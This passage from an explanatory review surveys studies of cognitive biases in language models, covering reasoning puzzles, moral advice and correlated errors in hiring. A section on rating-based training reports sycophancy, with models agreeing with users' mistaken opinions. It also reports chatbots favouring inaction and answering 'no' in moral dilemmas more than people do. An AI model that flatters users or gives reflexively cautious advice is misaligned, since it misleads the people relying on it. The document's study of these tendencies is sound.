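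Written reasoning can't explain all of the later improvement, since ChatGPT-4 still got 88 per cent right when told to give only a short answer. Practice on similar problems may have helped. GPT-3-davinci-003 got none of the bat-and-ball problems right at first, but 78 per cent after seeing 30 solved examples in the prompt. In an earlier version of the paper, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) reworded these problems to remove the phrase "more than", and the same model then got all of them right. So it could do the arithmetic, but had been thrown off by the same phrase that misleads people.

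Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that believable conclusions sway both language models and people. Both reason more reliably when the content of a problem supports the correct inference. The similar results may not reflect a shared shortcoming, because a model that merely preferred familiar sentences would behave in much the same way. Such a model would favour "roses are flowers" over "dogs are flowers" whatever the premises.

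Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, found that most of the models' errors were not human-like. They gave seven models 12 tasks from the psychology of reasoning, ten times each, and checked whether each wrong answer was the one that people typically give. GPT-4 gave the typical human error in 4 per cent of its responses and some other wrong answer in 15 per cent. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 22 and 44 per cent, and for Claude 2 they were about 12 and 22 per cent. Some of these other errors were wrong final answers after sound reasoning, which the researchers counted as not human-like.

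Results differ a lot between puzzles. GPT-3.5 reached the right answer by sound reasoning in only 29 per cent of all its responses, yet it solved the classic Monty Hall problem ten times out of ten, as did GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2. Memory is a more plausible explanation for this than reasoning, since most people get the puzzle wrong and GPT-3.5 reasoned poorly overall. The Linda problem, the standard test of the conjunction fallacy, is also famous, but GPT-3.5 was right once in ten attempts and Claude 2 twice, so a puzzle's fame was not enough to ensure that a model avoided the human error.

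The claim that human errors "disappeared" in ChatGPT therefore holds for the cognitive reflection test but not for every test of judgement. Anchoring may even have emerged as models developed. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023) found several human effects in GPT-3 but no anchoring, while later studies with other tests have found anchoring in newer models.

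### Errors that follow the probability of the text

McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, proposed a rival account that starts from how models are trained, not from human psychology. Because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, they expected a model to do better when the task is common in its training text, and when the question and the right answer are likely pieces of text. None of these factors should matter if a question has one correct answer and the model follows the right procedure.

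They illustrate this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "tqxxa". Both take the same work to decode. But people on internet forums often use the shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, so a model has seen many more examples of it.

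Accuracy also depends on how likely the hidden message is. In rot-13, "grn" stands for "tea" and "gra" stands for "ten". A model that has just decoded "a cup of" and comes to "gra" should write "ten", but its training on English favours "tea". GPT-4 decoded rot-13 more accurately than rarer shifts, and likely messages more accurately than unlikely ones. In 2024 the same researchers tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, particularly on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the right answer was likely text.

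This kind of error is largely specific to machines. A person decoding a message with a table of letters might also misread "ten" as "tea", but wouldn't find a shift of 12 much harder than a shift of 13.

The same account could explain several humanlike results, including those on questions with a false assumption. An example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", where the correct name is Noah. In a study by Hagendorff and colleagues, GPT-3-davinci-003 accepted the false assumption in 72 per cent of such questions, even though its answers to follow-up questions showed that it had the relevant information. Hagendorff and Fabi point out that people seldom answer a question by disputing it, so a model's training text would contain few such replies. The model may accept the assumption because a direct answer is the more likely text, whereas people may accept it because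 they read too quickly.

Models do not always repeat popular beliefs. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 popular myths were true, including the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. GPT-4o accepted 24 per cent, Llama 3.3 70B 22 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model 8 per cent each. Comparable figures for people were 51 and 63 per cent. The web contains the myths but also many articles debunking them, and a true-or-false question may make a model more likely to reply with the debunking. Koopman and Zuccon say that they cannot determine the reason, partly because most developers do not disclose their training data.

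### Forty-five models and eight biases

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger survey in *The Bias is in the Details*. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases. One scenario tests framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different ways. It offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11 per cent mortality rate and one with an 83 per cent success rate. The first surgeon is better, because 89 per cent of that surgeon's patients survive, but the second description sounds more reassuring.

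The researchers filled in each scenario in 25 different ways and wrote each version at five levels of detail, producing 27,500 prompts. They collected about 2.9 million responses from 45 models. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of bias-consistent answers ranged from 17.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. GPT-4.1 was almost level with o4-mini, at 17.9 per cent. Larger models generally did better, but the gains shrank above 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

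A model can give biased answers without understanding the questions, so the range does not measure how human the models are. One question describes a room full of people who start laughing and asks whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, because nothing in the scene supports either, so random guessing would give a biased answer two times in three. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave biased answers to 79 per cent of questions of this type. Much of its high average could come from not understanding the questions.

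Some answers that count as biased are defensible. In one example, the choice is between a certain 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 coins and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, so the researchers count taking the certain 100 as biased. But somebody who needs exactly 100 coins could reasonably choose the certain 100.

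Models resisted confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, much better than representativeness bias, the tendency to judge by resemblance to a stereotype. Knipper and colleagues quote a response in which Gemma 2 9B wrote that clothing has no definite link to profession, then picked the casually dressed man as the likelier photographer. More detailed prompts usually reduced bias, but they made models more likely to attribute people's behaviour to character when circumstances could explain it. If a single human-like way of thinking caused all eight biases, the results would probably be more alike across them.

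### A famous puzzle with a different prize

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, June 2026) compared 50 ordinary probability exercises from a university textbook with 20 counterintuitive problems, including disguised versions of famous puzzles. In one problem, a basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones, and a blindfolded man who can tell the colours apart with 85 per cent accuracy says that he has picked a green apple. The probability that he is right is only 39 per cent, although his accuracy may seem to imply 85 per cent. If he judged every apple once, he would on average correctly call 5.1 green apples green and wrongly call 8.1 red ones green, so only 5.1 of the 13.2 apples he called green would be green.

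The eight models were Mistral Large 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, plus four from Chinese developers: Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Qwen 3.5. The researchers tested each in two versions, with and without written-out reasoning, and asked every question four times. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the ordinary exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest on the counterintuitive problems, at 0.84. Reasoning made little difference on the ordinary exercises, where the models already got nearly everything right. On the counterintuitive problems, it clearly helped every model except Mistral Large 3.

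The gap between 0.96 and 0.59 measures more than bias, because some of the counterintuitive problems also need longer calculations and others are ambiguous. In one ambiguous problem, a thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and a witness sees that one of the two is a petunia. The official probability that both are petunias is 1/2, which is right if the witness happened to see just one of the plants, because 50 of the other 100 are petunias. If the witness knows only that at least one is a petunia, the answer is 1/3. A model could use the second reading and be marked wrong without showing any bias.

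Comparing famous puzzles with disguised versions gives better evidence of how much models rely on memory. Avena and colleagues kept the probabilities and changed the story. The models were nearly perfect on most of the originals, but their accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on average on the disguised versions. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzles despite the disguise, so the true effect of memory may be larger.

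The researchers also altered the Monty Hall problem so that the famous answer is wrong. Their companion collection, *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), gives the full text. The three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, whose billionaire owner will pay a great deal to get it back. The contestant wants the golden sheep and can tell the two sheep apart, but the host can't. The contestant chooses a door. The host then opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two, and the contestant sees the ordinary sheep. Should the contestant switch?

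Consider 600 games in which the first choice falls equally often on each prize:

| First door hides | Games | Host shows the ordinary sheep | Staying wins | Switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Ordinary sheep | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 600 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

If the first door hides the golden sheep, the host has to open the door with the ordinary one. If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host has to show the golden one, which didn't happen. If it hides the car, the host shows the ordinary sheep half the time. So the contestant sees what the puzzle describes in 300 of the 600 games, and staying wins 200 of them. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

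P(golden first | ordinary shown) = (1 × 1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

Several models nevertheless recommended switching, which is the memorised answer. Switching is still good advice for a contestant who wants the car, because it wins the car with probability 2/3, but it wins the golden sheep only a third of the time.

This mistake also differs from the usual human one. People who get the original puzzle wrong think that switching makes no difference, and they would probably think the same here. A model that answers "switch" avoids that error by reproducing the solution to a different problem. A person who had read about Monty Hall and skimmed the new version could make the same mistake. Both would be misidentifying the problem, which a bias in judging probabilities does not explain.

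Avena and colleagues conclude that the models inherited flawed heuristics from their training data. Their results fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because the researchers did not compare the models with people or vary what the models had learned. Stronger models have appeared since June 2026 and may do better on the same problems.

### Does more reasoning remove a bias?

If dual-process theory applied to machines, a model that thought for longer should be less biased. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in something that should not affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered on a numbered scale, and Kraishan scored the difference as

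*s* = *k*(μ_T − μ_C)/(*n* − 1)

Here μ_T is the average answer with the irrelevant feature, μ_C is the average without it, and *n* is the number of points on the scale. The factor *k* is +1 or −1 and makes the score positive when the answer moves in the direction expected of people. On an 11-point scale, for example, an average shift of two points in that direction scores 0.2. A score of zero means the feature made no difference on average.

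The seven models formed four pairs, with and without reasoning: two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the thinking and standard versions of Qwen3, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on and off. They answered 12,350 prompts in total. The reasoning model was not less biased than its partner in any of the four families. On average, its scores were 0.031 further from zero, but this difference could easily be chance.

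The direction of the scores was more surprising. These are averages over all seven models:

| Bias | What is expected to sway people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number | +0.163 |
| Availability | How easily examples come to mind | −0.035 |
| Escalation of commitment | What they have already invested | −0.070 |
| Confirmation | What they already believe | −0.139 |
| Framing | Whether they see options as gains or losses | −0.336 |
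| Loss aversion | Losses mattering more than equal gains | −0.586 |

Only anchoring moved the models' answers in the human direction, while framing reliably moved them the opposite way. Escalation, confirmation and loss aversion also moved them the opposite way in all seven models, but five scenarios per bias are too few to be confident that other scenarios would give the same result. The loss aversion results, for instance, varied so much between scenarios that the confidence interval runs from −0.914 to +0.031.

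Kraishan hypothesizes that training on human preferences may have pushed models past neutrality. For example, a model trained to sound rational might compare only average payoffs and so appear to have the opposite of loss aversion. The study had no human participants, so "the human direction" is the benchmark's prediction, and people might not have followed it on these scenarios.

Studies that count only bias-consistent answers can miss reversals. Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning models were less affected by framing. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 gave the biased answer to 14 per cent of framing questions, compared with 40 per cent for the ordinary Qwen2.5 of the same size. But their score would not distinguish a model that ignores the frame from one that overcorrects for it. On anchoring, the two models gave biased answers at almost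 the same rate, about 27 and 28 per cent.

The study is weaker evidence on whether larger budgets help, because the requested budget did not control how long most of the models reasoned. Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest one. Only Claude's reasoning clearly grew with the budget, from nothing to an average of 620 tokens, but its overall susceptibility to bias stayed about the same. The study doesn't show whether many thousands of tokens would remove Claude's biases.

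This does not refute the resource-rational explanation of anchoring. The prompt supplied the anchors, as the wheel of fortune did, and more effort may not correct that kind of anchoring in people either. Asking the models to restate the numbers in the prompt lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but by an average of only 0.015, and the result just missed statistical significance.

This is compatible with Avena and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps. Probability problems can be solved by following a procedure, as can many of the problems that reasoning models practise on in training. A manager has no similar procedure for deciding how much to discount an irrelevant number. Reasoning may therefore remove errors that a calculation would expose but leave other biases in place, a narrower benefit than dual-process theory would predict.

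### Telling a bias from a memorised answer

Rewording a problem is one way to tell a memorised answer from a bias. A memorised answer should become less reliable, while a bias should persist as long as the misleading feature remains. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the intuitive but wrong answer to most of Hagendorff and colleagues' new bat-and-ball problems, which points to a bias because it could not have memorised those exact answers. It might still have learned a pattern of wording, and its perfect score on problems without the phrase "more than" suggests that it had. That doesn't rule out a human-like bias, because the same phrase leads people to subtract.

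The opposite test keeps the familiar wording and changes the problem, as the golden sheep puzzle does. In that puzzle, answering "stay" suggests correct reasoning, "makes no difference" suggests the human error, and "switch" suggests the memorised solution. A count of right and wrong answers would combine the last two. Avena and colleagues do not break down the wrong answers, so it is unclear how many models made each mistake.

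*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On a test of confirmation bias, only ChatGPT in Russian showed an error similar to the human one, and in every other case the models were more accurate than people. A general flaw in a model's reasoning should not depend so much on the language of the question, so the text that the model learned from in each language is a more likely cause.

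Researchers can also look inside the network. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, gave models prompts that encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the models' internal activity with 97.8 per cent accuracy. This alone is weak evidence of a stable bias, because the classifier may have detected only what the prompt recommended. But when the researchers altered the activity directly, biased answers fell by 26 to 32 per cent. This did little harm to Llama-3.3-70B's other abilities, while Qwen2.5-72B lost up to 19 percentage points on other tests. So the models seem to contain something that influences biased answers across many questions, which is hard to explain by memory of individual puzzles, though it could still be a pattern learned from human text.

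Sacco (2025), in *Biases, evolutionary mismatch and the comparative analysis of human versus artificial cognition*, replied to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi that many human biases could have been useful for foraging and survival in small societies. If so, a machine without that history would have little reason to develop them by itself, and finding one in a language model would suggest that the model inherited it from humans rather than that the two share a method of thinking.

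The most direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on text with and without a particular human mistake, and then give both new problems. If only the first model made the mistake, it would have inherited it from the text. If both did, the cause would be something else, such as the training method or a limit that any learner has. Koopman and Zuccon propose an experiment of this kind for psychological myths. They would further train the fully open model OLMo 2 on text that supports or refutes the myths.

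## Moral advice: a human bias that training can enlarge

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by failing to act. Suppose a disease kills 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents all those deaths but itself kills 5 in 10,000. A parent who refuses the vaccine for fear of causing the child's death doubles the child's risk of dying. Ritov and Baron found in 1990 that people became more reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine's risk was ambiguous.

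Chatbots have this bias too. It is a good case for studying how a flaw gets into a model, because researchers have compared versions of one model from different stages of training.

### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or report unethical practices, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought (Dolan 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1.

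In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people. They were also more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time, on average, when it did not. These figures show a large omission bias in the models and almost none in people.

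Two further studies in the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, with 474 and 491 people, found the same bias and a second one, a tendency to answer "no". When the researchers reworded a question so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant, most models other than GPT-4o still leaned towards "no", and so reversed their advice. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

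It is easy to mistake one bias for the other. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, use the example of a friend who could put a badly injured deer out of its misery. The table adds reversed versions of their two questions and shows how somebody with only one of the biases would answer:

| Situation | Question | Always does nothing | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting for instructions | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | No | No |
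| The friend is waiting for instructions | Will you leave the deer alive? | Yes | No |
| The friend is about to kill the deer | Will you stop your friend? | No | No |
| The friend is about to kill the deer | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No |

If researchers ask only whether to intervene, both biases produce the same answers. The reversed questions tell them apart.

Only the preference for "no" is plainly a mistake. Someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die could consistently decline both to order the deer's death and to prevent it. But that belief is no reason to change one's advice when the question is reworded so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings.

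Models' preference for "no" also appears outside moral dilemmas. People tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" in English questions increased the answers equivalent to "no" by between 31 and 203 per cent, depending on the model. Models seem unlikely to have inherited this tendency from people, who lean the other way.

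### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

To find the source of the two biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only been pretrained, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission bias and a strong preference for "no". Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots.

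The result for the pretrained version would be weak evidence on its own, because a model that hardly follows a question can't show much bias, as happened with the smallest models in Hagendorff and colleagues' tests. Centaur's result partly removes this worry, because Centaur was trained on experiments in which people answer questions and still lacked both biases. But all three versions come from the same family of models.

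Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published their training data and methods. OLMo is normally fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of example dialogues, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They fine-tuned each model on each collection separately, which gave four combinations, and repeated each combination three times with different random seeds, because chance details such as the order of the examples can change a model's biases.

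They then measured 32 biases in every model. As in Kraishan's study, each score came from comparing answers to matched prompts and could range from −1 to 1. A model's 32 scores form its profile, and the distance between two profiles shows how much the models' biases differ. If the fine-tuning data determined the biases, models fine-tuned on the same examples should have the most similar profiles. If the pretrained model determined them, models built from the same pretrained model should have similar profiles even when the examples change.

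| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models built on the same pretrained model were about 11 per cent closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4 per cent for models fine-tuned on the same data. The same pattern held in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. The pretrained model therefore matters more than the fine-tuning data, but most of the variation remains when models are grouped by either one. Grouping by pretrained model scored only 0.10 on a measure of how cleanly groups separate, where 1 is perfect.

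The result is clearer for one form of belief bias, the one in the syllogisms about roses and dogs. Both pretrained models scored near zero on valid arguments. Their usual fine-tuning raised T5's score to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's to −0.32. When the models were fine-tuned on each other's data instead, most versions of T5 still scored above zero and most versions of OLMo still scored below it.

T5 and OLMo showed almost none of this bias before fine-tuning, just as the pretrained Llama lacked a strong omission bias. The two studies may be reconciled if fine-tuning brings out a bias and the pretrained model influences its direction. Itzhak and colleagues call the hidden tendency in the pretrained model a "latent bias", though they infer it from what models do after fine-tuning.

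Their experiment doesn't settle the question for moral advice, because they swapped example answers and did not test training on human ratings. Even if the cause lies in pretraining, it may not be the human text. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which could explain a difference between them.

### How ratings can exaggerate a preference

Maier told Dolan that the biases came from attempts to make the model behave as its developer and users thought a good chatbot should. Training on human ratings can make a model follow the raters' preferences far more consistently than the raters themselves do.

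Agreement with the user is a simple example. Suppose a user states a mistaken opinion, and raters compare an answer that agrees with one that politely corrects it. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the answer that agrees, perhaps because it is more pleasant or because they share the mistake, the scoring network will learn to score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

With nothing to restrain the training that follows, the model would learn to agree every time, since the agreeable answer always scores higher. Developers therefore usually penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If it originally agreed half the time, the ideal result of training is a ratio of agreeable answers to corrections of

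e^(0.41/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of agreeable answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Only the strongest of these penalties keeps the model at the raters' 60 per cent. Real training is more complicated, but the calculation shows how a slight human preference can become one the model follows almost every time. If raters slightly prefer cautious moral advice, the same process could give a chatbot a stronger omission bias than people have. This is only a possible explanation, because the comparison of Llama versions doesn't separate the effect of ratings from that of example answers.

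Researchers call a model's learned agreement with users sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues examined it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024). Parikh (2026) tested 45 models with tag questions, which end in phrases such as "isn't it?". According to Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Parikh reports a trend across model generations, which Parikh's title calls a reversal. The sycophancy of older models is therefore a poor guide to that of newer ones.

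A model may often answer "yes" without agreeing with anyone. Huang tested ten recent models on moral dilemmas in which no user gave an opinion, collecting about 1.35 million answers. Some questions asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether the model opposed it. Huang also changed the order of the answers and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

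On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 in the ordinary yes/no format. Of this, 0.70 was a preference for the word "no" and 0.21 was a preference for the answer printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, had an overall bias of only 0.08 in the same format. But when letters replaced the words, it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, which a test using only "yes" and "no" would have missed.

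The models' judgements were steadier when Huang let them answer in their own words. They chose one course of action in 97.5 per cent of responses, and these choices closely matched their numerical ratings in other tests (median correlation 0.87). Much of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from the answer format. People who ask a chatbot for advice could avoid some of it by not insisting on a yes or no.

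### Shortcuts that save effort and shortcuts copied from people

Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, distinguish two ways a model could acquire a mental shortcut, or heuristic. It may learn during training to use a shortcut when a full calculation would take too much computation, which they call instrumental use. Or it may absorb the shortcut from human data and use it even when it saves no computation, which they call mimetic absorption. A shortcut absorbed this way is an inherited flaw. Instrumental use would instead support the argument that machines share human limits, because any learner with finite computation benefits from saving effort.

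Mukherjee and Chang looked for absorbed shortcuts by giving a model new versions of the Linda problem, with 100 trials of each. When they changed only the name in the familiar story, the model never committed the conjunction fallacy. In another version, they showed it a paragraph about somebody's hobby and asked who was more likely to have written it, a person with a certain occupation or a person with both that occupation and that hobby. It chose the second option 96 per cent of the time, although everybody in the second group is also in the first. It corrected its answer when reminded of this.

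Mukherjee and Chang also used a game based on the Keynesian beauty contest, in which players try to anticipate each other's choices. The model calculated exhaustively until the task became too demanding, then abruptly switched to simple heuristics. They take this as evidence of instrumental use, and the Linda results as evidence of absorption.

The beauty contest supports their distinction better than the Linda problems do. They expect absorbed shortcuts to appear everywhere, but the conjunction fallacy appeared in 0 to 96 per cent of trials, depending on the Linda problem. The model may have absorbed both the human error and the textbook correction, and applied the correction only where the puzzle was recognisable.

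More computation should weaken a shortcut that saves effort, but it may not affect one absorbed in training. Huang's results show both patterns in moral dilemmas. Reasoning brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting reduced the preference for a position on the page from 0.13 to 0.02, but did not clearly change the preference for one of the answer words. Lee and colleagues reduced omission bias by prompting models to consider moral principles before answering. But in some cases the models then leaned towards action in both versions of a dilemma, which is also inconsistent.

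### Are models making human biases worse?

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue much more broadly that models amplify human biases, that many of these biases grow stronger with each generation, and that people then adopt them from the models. Their July 2026 paper is a commentary on their own and other people's experiments and presents no new data. They disclose that Lehr owns equity in Cangrade, a company involved in removing bias from machine learning models, and state that Cangrade does not build language models, did not fund the work and does not expect to profit from it.

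Cheung and colleagues' study, which the commentary cites, only partly supports the claim about amplification. The models' omission bias was stronger than people's, but their preference for "no" had no human counterpart. The study also doesn't show that either bias grew from one generation to the next.

Lehr and Banaji, with Yash Lothe, provide more direct evidence in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, a study of how models infer character from faces. GPT-4o appeared more biased than people when judging competence, the one trait with comparable human data. The result was similar whether the model chose between two faces or gave ratings on a nine-point scale. But the researchers had told the model to rely on its instincts when unsure, and they call for tests without that instruction. Repeated answers from one model may also vary less than answers from many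 people, which can make a standardised effect look larger even if the average shift is the same.

The claim that biases grow with each generation is less convincing as a general rule. Lee and colleagues tested models on 218 paired dilemmas like the one about the deer. They counted a model as biased on a pair if it recommended doing nothing both times, even though this led to opposite outcomes. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model was less biased:

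| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12 billion parameters) | 29.8% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8 billion) | 11.0% (70 billion) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% (9 billion) | 16.5% (27 billion) |

These percentages don't measure omission bias alone. In both versions of every dilemma, "no" meant doing nothing, so a model that preferred the word "no" would also count as biased. The researchers also selected dilemmas that were likely to provoke the bias. The eight models they tested averaged about 30 per cent on these dilemmas, but only about 17 per cent on a random sample. A low score doesn't guarantee good judgement. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose inaction twice in only 6.3 per cent of pairs, but chose action twice in 22.7 per cent.

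There is also some evidence of improvement over time. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that newer models tend to have a weaker bias towards "yes" on one set of medical questions. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Claude lacked an "associative bias" that distorts human judgements about causes, while the older GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers. The typical human errors on the cognitive reflection test also nearly vanished as OpenAI's models developed. Huang, however, found that neither a model's release date nor its size predicted which biases it had.

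Marin-Llobet and colleagues could reply that the remaining biases have become harder to see. They cite research in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly, yet assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs and were more likely to convict them. According to the commentary, fine-tuning reduces open prejudice but not hidden prejudice, which grows as models get larger. This is a serious objection to relying on direct questions, but it doesn't explain why larger models would show less omission bias on paired dilemmas, which never ask a model about its bias. The evidence fits better with different biases following separate trends than with all of them falling or rising together.

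### Biases towards invented groups

Some biases have no obvious human source. Marin-Llobet and colleagues note that models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, and they think this preference is unlikely to come from training data. They also cite Wu, Liu, Bai and Griffiths (2025), who had models choose candidates from social groups invented for the experiment. The models came to favour some groups over others, although there was no existing prejudice to pick up and the researchers had controlled for the candidates' actual quality.

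Wu and colleagues attribute such biases to "adaptive exploration", in which a learner uses early results to decide what to try next. A simplified example shows how this could create a prejudice between equally capable groups. Suppose that an employer hires one person from each of two groups, that people from both groups succeed half the time, and that the employer then keeps hiring from whichever group did better. There is a one in two chance that exactly one of the first two hires succeeds, so half of all such employers will prefer one group after two hires. Later failures may lower the preferred group's success rate, but it will stay above zero, while the other group's rate will remain at zero because the employer never hires from it again.

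A person who hired this way would form the same prejudice, even knowing nothing about the groups beforehand. If this is what happened in the models, the bias comes from a limit that any learner faces when it has to choose while still learning. That would be evidence that machines share human shortcomings, though not by inheriting them from human text. The models may instead have learned from people to settle on a favourite too early, in which case only the choice of group would be new. Either way, requiring the model to keep trying candidates from both groups might prevent the bias, whereas removing prejudiced sentences from the training data would not.

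## Many copies of one model making the same mistake

The employers in that example form different prejudices. Of 1,000 who each hire one person from each group, about 250 will come to prefer the first group, about 250 the second, and 500 neither, so an applicant whom one employer rejects can try another. If all 1,000 use copies of a model that already favours one group, they will all prefer that group. A human recruiter with the same prejudice would affect only one employer's vacancies.

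*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) cites the case of Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly turned down for jobs. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision makers rely on one algorithm, by analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop whose plants are all alike.

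### What correlation does to an average

Suppose that 100 employers consider the same applicants, and that each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the qualified ones. A qualified applicant then loses ten of the 100 jobs on average, whether or not the employers' mistakes are related. But the spread around that average depends on how far the mistakes coincide. If a single judgement has variance σ² and any two judgements have correlation ρ, the average of *N* judgements has variance

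σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

This comes from adding up *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by *N*². For a mistake that happens 10 per cent of the time, σ² is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is then:

| Correlation between employers' mistakes | Standard deviation of the share of 100 employers who err |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
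| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

If the mistakes are independent, most qualified applicants are wrongly rejected for 4 to 16 of the 100 jobs, which is only a nuisance. If the correlation is 1, nine in ten are never wrongly rejected and one in ten is rejected for all 100. The identical models make no more mistakes than the independent recruiters did, but their mistakes all fall on the same people.

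Adding judges hardly helps, because *N* appears only in the second term. With a correlation of 0.5, going from 100 judges to a million lowers the standard deviation from 0.213 to 0.212. The average of *N* correlated judges varies as much as the average of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 100 judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent judges.

### Do models from different developers err alike?

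Employers could buy from competing developers, which ought to lower the correlation. To measure how much difference this makes, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If they had chosen at random |
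|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

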